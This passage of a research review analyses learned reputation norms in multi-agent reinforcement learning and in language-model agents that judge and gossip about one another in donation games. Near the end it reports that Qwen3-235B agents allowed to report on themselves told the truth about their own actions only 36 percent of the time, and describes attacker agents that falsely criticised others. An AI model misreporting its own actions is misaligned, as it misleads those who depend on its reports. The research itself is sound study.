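Song and colleagues tested populations made up entirely of COOPER agents. The main runs had 10 agents, 50 rounds per episode, b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, which gives a b/c ratio of only 1.67, compared with 5 in most earlier studies. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and the other agents have few. Small-world networks, which combine local links with some long-range ones, came second, and fully connected networks came last. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did worse on all three. On a fully connected network, they ended up defecting even with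 c = 0.1.

The researchers varied several features of the scale-free network.

| Version | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all opinions start at 0 | 73% |
| All opinions start at −1 | 56% |
| Opinions start at random | 48% |
| All opinions start at 1 | 38% |
| Agents can manipulate their gossip | 47% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |

With the same algorithm and payoffs, changing the starting opinions moved cooperation between 38 and 73 percent. Song and colleagues suggest that opinions starting at 1 can only fall, which leaves agents little room to distinguish one another.

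Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation noticeably, and removing the judging module eliminated it. The second result was inevitable, because gossip has no information to pass on if all opinions start at 0 and nobody revises them after an encounter.

COOPER also moderately improved cooperation in the coin game, where two agents move around a small grid and collect coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

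### A norm that rewards defection

On fully connected networks, all 10 agents learned to defect on partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had just defected on. This norm is quite unlike the leading eight. In the rule Song and colleagues describe, an agent cooperates if its opinion of the partner is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. Between these values, the chance of cooperation rises steadily. In their worked example, an agent lowers its opinion of the partner by 1 after cooperating and raises it by 1 after defecting.

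Under this rule, an "opinion" records only its holder's last action, not the partner's conduct. Two agents that begin with neutral opinions both cooperate, then both defect, then both cooperate again. They cooperate half the time, which may be why fully connected networks came last.

Song and colleagues call the policy a Nash equilibrium, but they check only one deviation, in which an agent defects once and then returns to the rule. That agent gets 0.5 in the first encounter and −0.3 in the second, for the same total of 0.2 as an agent that never deviated. An agent that always defects earns an average of 0.25 per encounter, against 0.10 for an agent that follows the rule, because its partner continues to alternate and the defector gets 0.5 and then 0. The stated rule leaves out gossip, which might lead partners to treat defectors worse, but the norm as described does not deter constant defection.

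On scale-free networks, hubs learned a pattern similar to alternation, while leaves became more generous. A leaf always cooperated, except that after mutual cooperation it cooperated only sometimes. Taken literally, this rule is even easier to exploit, because an agent that always defects never produces mutual cooperation and so always gets the leaf's help. By contrast, agents following the leading eight mostly cooperate if the partner cooperated last time and defect if it did not.

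### How much of COOPER is indirect reciprocity?

In COOPER, 10 agents play 50 rounds per episode, so each pair meets between five and six times on average. An agent judges its partner on their shared history. Agents could therefore respond directly to how a partner treated them, as in any repeated game, and would have little need for a reputation system.

Song and colleagues lengthened the episodes for larger populations, so that each pair still met about five times. They attribute the fall in cooperation to slower gossip, since the average distance between agents rose from about 1.6 links to about 3. Longer waits between meetings would also explain it. If an agent discounts rewards by γ per round, its next meeting with the same partner has an average weight of

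γ / [γ + (n − 1)(1 − γ)]

in a population of n. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiment, this is 0.92 for 10 agents, 0.77 for 30 and 0.63 for 60. Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation in this game only if the weight is above c/b = 0.6. At 60 agents there is hardly any margin left, even before one allows for the end of the episode.

A further complication is that the population of 60 agents went through only a sixth as many training episodes as the population of 10, because all three populations trained for the same number of rounds.

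A clearer test would let each pair meet only once per episode. An agent would then have no further use for its own opinion of a partner, although others might, and the incentive problem of public labels would return. This problem arose with the reciprocity gradient, whose ratings became constant when pairs met only once.

Better evidence for indirect reciprocity comes from runs in which one COOPER agent joined nine agents with fixed rules. In one of them, the residents defected unless their opinion of a partner was above 0.5. Each opinion started at 0 and rose by 0.25 whenever the partner cooperated with them. Without gossip, the newcomer would have to help a resident three times before getting anything back. It would give up 0.9 and get back only about 0.5 from the two or three remaining encounters. With gossip, helping one resident also improves the newcomer's standing with others, so it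 can benefit from cooperating. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate. When it occupied a hub, its favourable opinions spread and the residents began to cooperate with one another, so it acted much like a seed. However, these residents already rewarded good reputations, unlike unconditional defectors.

### Whether consensus terms choose the equilibrium

Both methods can include a consensus term, which penalises learners whose opinions differ from their neighbours'. This term might determine in advance which equilibrium the learners reach.

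Suppose two judges rate the same agent 0.9 and 0.1. A penalty on the squared difference between their ratings pushes both towards 0.5, whatever the agent did. If both rate the agent 0, there is no penalty, even if the agent always cooperates. This consensus term therefore favours shared norms over mixtures of norms, but it does not distinguish a shared norm that supports cooperation from one that marks everybody Bad.

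The term can still influence which norm agents come to share, by favouring opinions that are already common or held by well-connected agents. If agents repeatedly adopt the average opinion of their neighbours, each agent's influence on the final consensus is proportional to its number of links. An agent with seven links has three and a half times the influence of an agent with two.

Ren and colleagues varied the weight LR2 gives to pressure to agree from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A weight of 0.2 gave the most cooperation at each of the four temptations. At T = 1.37, a weight of 1 gave the least.

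COOPER's consensus term cannot explain the norms that emerged from scratch, because Song and colleagues set its weight to 0 in those runs. They set it to 0.5 when a single COOPER agent joined agents with fixed rules. The fixed-rule agents all raised their opinion of partners that cooperated and lowered it for partners that defected, so the term pulled the newcomer towards an established form of image scoring. The runs with fixed-rule agents show that COOPER can adapt to a norm, but its training objective already favoured that norm.

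### One learner that sets the norm

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) avoid the problem of agreement by returning to an imposed norm, which a reinforcement learner chooses. The learner sets the norm for a population of 100 imitators but does not play the game itself. The imitators are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or discriminators. The benefit of cooperation is 10, its cost is 1, errors in acting and labelling each occur 1 percent of the time, and labels are public.

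At each step, the learner observes a sample of between 1 and 1,000 encounters and picks one of the sixteen norms. From this sample, it has to infer which of 5,151 possible mixtures of the three strategies the agents are using. Labels settle under the chosen norm, and then one randomly chosen agent may copy another or try a strategy at random. The learner's reward is the share of encounters that end in cooperation.

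Pires and colleagues trained the learner for 2 million steps in four ways, using either one copy of the population or several in parallel, with or without occasional resets to a random mixture. Populations near universal defection change very slowly, so a learner with a single population can train on little else for a long time and lose its ability to handle other mixtures. Training on parallel populations gave better results on average. The researchers tested the trained learners by running 2,000 steps from every possible starting mixture and measuring cooperation over the last 1,000.

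With one observed encounter per step, the learner could maintain cooperation only from a narrow range of mixtures, and did about as well as choosing norms at random. Larger samples usually helped. With 1,000 encounters, the learner succeeded from a much wider range and matched its norms more closely to the mixture.

No amount of observation helped when the population consisted mainly of cooperators and defectors. Neither type looks at labels, so defectors replace cooperators under any norm. Discriminators could prevent this only if their share exceeded the tipping point, which is about 10 percent here and cannot be lowered by any choice of norm.

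In the appendix's comparison, keeping stern judging or image scoring throughout produced more cooperation than the trained learner did, even when the learner saw many encounters. Above the tipping point, stern judging already favours discriminators over defectors, so repeatedly switching norms has little benefit and can do harm. Image scoring may have done well because the test was short. Cooperation under image scoring erodes slowly, and each agent has only about 20 chances to change its strategy in 2,000 steps.

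In principle, a flexible norm-setter could do better than a fixed norm just below the tipping point. With 5 discriminators and 95 defectors, a discriminator under stern judging earns about 0.26 less than a defector, because it helps the many defectors labeled Good. Under always Bad, it finds hardly anyone to help and earns only about 0.01 less. Without random experiments, the chance that the 5 discriminators grow to 11 before dying out is about 20 percent under stern judging and about 44 percent under always Bad. Once there are 11, the norm-setter should switch to stern judging.

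It is hard to know when to switch. Under always Bad, discriminators and defectors both defect almost all the time, so increasing the number of discriminators from 5 to 15 adds only about one act of cooperation per 1,000 encounters. Even the largest sample would hardly reveal the change. Pires and colleagues similarly found that the norm in force strongly affects how well one can identify a mixture.

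The design may also make the learner's task harder than necessary. The learner receives only the shares of the four combinations of action and partner's label, not the norm that produced the labels, and its network has no memory of earlier steps. The printed formula for these shares also treats a donor's action as independent of the recipient's label. If everybody discriminated and half the agents were Good, the formula would give a sample in which a quarter of the observations were help for a Bad agent, although discriminators never help Bad agents. If the program uses this formula, the sample does not show the behaviour that distinguishes discriminators from a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Pires and colleagues present the study as work in progress and suggest networks with memory as a next step.

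### What breaks the tie

| | LR2 | COOPER | Central norm-setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gives labels their meaning | The reward formula | Learning, and each agent may read the scale differently | The strategies that imitators can use |
| Why a judge would judge well | Its verdicts change how its neighbours treat it | Its opinions guide its own actions | The learner's reward is the cooperation rate |
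| What favours cooperation | Defectors lose part of their reward | Repeated meetings and neutral starting opinions | Enough discriminators at the start |
| Where it fails | Eight partners per round, or 10 to 30 percent of agents with unscaled rewards | Cooperation falls in larger populations | Populations of mostly cooperators and defectors |

LR2 and the central norm-setter both fix the meaning of the labels in advance. An LR2 agent with a higher reputation keeps more of its payoff, so everyone would lose part of their reward in a mirror equilibrium, where all agents aim for a reputation of 0. In the central design, imitators can help Good partners and refuse Bad ones, but no available strategy does the reverse. Only COOPER does not fix the meaning in advance, and its agents ended up with opinions that do not reflect who cooperates.

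None of the three algorithms shows a way out of established, unconditional defection. LR2 starts with half the agents cooperating, and COOPER succeeded only once in a defecting population, with agents that already rewarded good reputations. The central norm-setter often got stuck near universal defection during training.

The central design could have the full problem of multiple equilibria if its population included reversed discriminators, which Pires and colleagues suggest adding. A norm-setter could then settle which of the two meanings the labels take by temporarily switching from stern judging, which works with either meaning, to simple standing, which works with only one.

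## Language-model agents that judge one another, 2024 to 2026

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human text, in which "good" and "bad" already have meanings. Agents built on them, unlike Q-learners, therefore do not have to discover that a Good label is a reason to help. They may still disagree about how an agent earns a Good label, because people disagree about this and different models may have learned different norms.

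### How 21 models judge

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge short stories about a donor and a recipient. Each prompt told the model its own earlier opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and whether the donor helped. The model then had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Five wordings, 16 names and nine contexts gave 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four cases that define a norm.

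The table shows how often each model answered "good" in three of the cases. In the fourth case, helping a Good partner, the models almost always answered "good", except for Gemma 2 27B (96 percent) and Llama 3.1 8B (85 percent). The percentages in the three columns would be 0, 0 and 100 under pure image scoring; 100, 0 and 100 under simple standing; 100, 0 and 0 under stern judging; and 0, 0 and 0 under shunning.

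| Model | Refusing a Bad partner | Refusing a Good partner | Helping a Bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 11% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 30% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 3% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 36% | 2% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 3% | 99% |
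| Phi-4 | 53% | 3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53% | 16% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% | 15% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68% | 3% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 25% | 97% |
| Grok 2 | 51% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 3% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 2% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 85% | 100% |

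All the models except Llama 2 7B, which approves of nearly everyone, judge conduct towards Good partners the same way. They differ on conduct towards Bad partners, which is also where the four standard norms differ. Most models' judgments fall between image scoring and simple standing, and in most families the later or larger model is closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to stern judging.

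Newer models approved of both justified and unjustified refusals more often than older models did. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, approval for refusing a Bad partner rose from 14 to 62 percent, and approval for refusing a Good partner rose from almost zero to 15 percent. The GPT models show the same pattern.

The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the percentages mostly reflect differences between prompts. Context had the largest effect. When the story described a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits, models were almost 40 percent less likely to approve of refusing a Bad partner than when the story was vague. Changing the names shifted the verdicts by nearly 10 percent at most. For example, models on average judged a woman who refused a man more kindly than a man who refused a woman.

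Some averages leave out many prompts because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help, and Llama 2 13B often wrote explanations that contained both "good" and "bad".

### What these norms would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then put each model's norm into a population of 100 imitators, who could be unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or discriminators. Everyone takes their opinions from the same language model, so the norm is imposed, with fractional entries. With public labels, b/c = 5 and error rates of 1 percent, the long-run cooperation rate was about 96 percent under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning. Most of the language models' norms produced rates between 50 and 75 percent. Of the models, Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation.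 Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did well, although neither follows a standard norm.

The earlier payoff calculations extend to fractional norms. Let g be the increase in the chance of a Good label when a player helps a Good partner instead of refusing, and let k be the same increase for a Bad partner. Defectors earn more than discriminators when the share of discriminators is below c / (bg(1 − 2e)). If k is positive, unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators when that share is above c / (bk(1 − 2e)). The table applies both formulas to some of the measured norms.

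| Norm | Defectors beat discriminators below | Cooperators beat discriminators above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 65% |
| Grok 2 | 20% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21% | Never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | Never |
| Llama 2 7B | Always | Never |

Under pure image scoring, the threshold at which cooperators stop spreading is also the one at which defectors are no longer at a disadvantage. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, the two thresholds are only slightly apart. Under Grok 2's norm, cooperators stop spreading while discriminators are still a large majority. This helps explain why Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well, and why Llama 2 7B's norm produced no cooperation.

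GPT-4o fits less well, since its norm produced little cooperation despite the wide margin. Pires and colleagues say this is because GPT-4o approves some refusals to help Good partners. That raises the tipping point from about 20 to 25 percent, which makes defection harder to leave.

The ranking of norms changed when labels were private. Cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm but stayed moderate under norms close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The shift towards simple standing therefore helps cooperation when all agents share one record and hurts it when they do not.

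However, the private version may exaggerate disagreement, because it treats a model that approves in half of all prompts as having an independent 50% chance of approving for each observer. Two people who described the same event to the same model in similar words would usually get the same answer.

### Telling models to promote cooperation

Instructions can change a model's norm, though not always usefully. Pires and colleagues tested four instructions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. With this instruction, the models on average approved more of helping Bad partners and less of refusing them, which brought their norms closer to image scoring.

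After the instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval for helping a Bad partner rose from 62 to 87 percent, and its approval for refusing to help one fell from 70 to 44 percent. With public labels, this is a change for the worse, because by the calculation above the model's norm kept out unconditional cooperators before the instruction but not afterwards. With private labels, the change could help.

The other instructions had less consistent effects. When asked what they would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 became much more tolerant of donors who refused to help Bad partners, and Llama 3.1 8B became harsher on everyone who helped. When asked what would happen if everybody judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B rated almost every donor Bad, including 98 percent of those who had helped a Good partner, which is close to a norm of always assigning Bad.

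Wei and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between September and December 2025. They used their three-player pot game, called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words, and asked for 50 verdicts on each case. Given only the basic rules, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every case, much as image scoring does.

The researchers then added background to the prompt. One version summarised what the leading eight norms have in common, and another explained that refusing to contribute can be an acceptable sanction. Both made the models more likely to approve of refusing when the other two players were Bad. The models seldom approved of refusing when only one was Bad, although the norms that best sustain cooperation in this game require approval in that case.

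These results do not continue the trend towards simple standing in the 2025 test, but the tasks are too different to show that the trend has reversed. In the story where Liam refuses Alice, she is the only recipient, while refusing to pay into a pot also hurts the Good player in the group. Nobody has yet given GPT-5 and the older models the same questions in both forms.

### Agents that gossip in public

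A norm elicited by a questionnaire may not be the one agents use when their own payoffs are at stake. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. The prompt in their system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and gives it a discount factor of 0.99.

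After each encounter, the recipient judges the donor by writing a public message in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Later donors can read all earlier messages. The researchers do not prescribe a norm, but they note in the prompt that messages may affect how others treat the donor.

Each run has nine agents and 36 encounters, one for each pair, and each agent decides only four times whether to give. The agents believe that the game continues indefinitely. A run is long enough to show whether they start to cooperate, but not whether cooperation would last.

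Zhu and colleagues argue that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least c/b, here 0.2, and note that universal defection is always an equilibrium too. Their proof uses a strategy in which donors help anyone who has not been reported for defecting, and recipients report truthfully. As written, this strategy has the same flaw as image scoring, because recipients would also report donors who refuse to help a known defector. Excusing such refusals, as simple standing does, repairs the argument.

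Recipients in that equilibrium have no incentive to tell the truth, because they never meet the same donor again. Imitators that chose their own norms were in a similar position, and their norms drifted. Language models may do better because they tend to praise generosity without being rewarded for it. Nearly all messages about donors who gave were praise. When donors refused, the models designed for step-by-step reasoning mostly criticised them, while the ordinary chat models mostly stayed neutral.

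The first two columns of figures below show cooperation without and with gossip. In the last two, recipients could only send a 0 or a 1. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip in words | 0 or 1, meaning not stated | 0 or 1, meaning stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
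| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, but not always for the same reason. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini almost stopped cooperating when the discount factor was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, but cooperated 80 and 97 percent of the time, respectively, when it was 0.5. They also almost always defected when the prompt announced that the game would end after 36 rounds, which removes the cooperative equilibrium. GPT-4o mini cooperated in at least 96 percent of encounters in all these cases, so its cooperation is little evidence that it responds to incentives.

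The main prompts also explained how to look for an equilibrium. Without that explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation fell from 94 to 58 percent and Kimi-K2's from 73 to 46 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 60 to 91 percent.

ALIGN agents also learned to withhold help from an added agent that always defected. That agent never sent messages, so others could refuse it without risking a bad report. In a harder test, two attackers defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else, but most models still earned more than the attackers did. Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. Qwen3-235B then stopped cooperating altogether, and its donors told the truth about their actions only 36 percent of the time.

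### When the label is only a 0 or a 1

The runs with binary signals come closest to the label problem in the older models. Cooperation among o4-mini agents was 20 percent when the prompt didn't say what 0 and 1 meant, and 99 percent when it said that 1 was positive and 0 negative. The same change raised cooperation among Llama 4 Maverick agents from 10 to 81 percent.

In one example from o4-mini, the donor refused to help because the signals had no agreed meaning, so it saw no reason to expect a good signal to bring later help. The recipient marked the refusal with a 0, as humans usually do. Both agents may have interpreted the digits the same way. The difficulty seems to have been that the donor could not count on others to act on that interpretation, a doubt that one sentence in the prompt removed.

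Zhu and colleagues also conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace gossip in words, because four models cooperated less with labelled digits than with messages. The evidence for this is weaker, since none of the four drops is much larger than its standard error and the other four models did as well or slightly better with digits. A shared meaning clearly mattered more than richer language.

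### Same set-up, different outcomes

Some ALIGN populations given the same starting instructions probably reached different equilibria. Zhu and colleagues report averages and standard errors, not individual runs. For Qwen3-235B with gossip, average cooperation was 69 percent, with a standard error of 24 points. Results from five runs can hardly vary that much unless some are close to 0 percent and others close to 100. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 60 percent and 22 points, suggest a similar split. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, by contrast, cooperated fully in every run.

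In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied donation games over successive generations of agents. Zhu and colleagues report that starting conditions mattered in these games too, with cooperation emerging only from favourable ones. Agents received information about others' interactions from a central source, so they did not depend on other agents to pass on honest verdicts. Each game had a fixed end, so self-interested agents with perfect foresight would have defected throughout. Any cooperation must therefore have come from the models' dispositions or from selection between generations.

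Siyue Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents explicit reputation scores in RepuNet, the system they describe in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*. Agents revise the scores after encounters and gossip, and use them to decide whether to keep a connection. According to Zhu and colleagues, the populations included altruistic agents from the start. As with seeds among Q-learners, this makes it harder to know whether the other agents would have cooperated without the altruists.

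In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that populations of language models converged on shared, arbitrary conventions without a central authority, and that a committed minority could tip a population into a different convention. Their games were simpler, and the agents carried no reputation labels. A natural next experiment would give ALIGN agents unexplained digits as labels and add a few agents that always use 0 for approval, to see whether the rest adopt this mirror convention or keep the human one.
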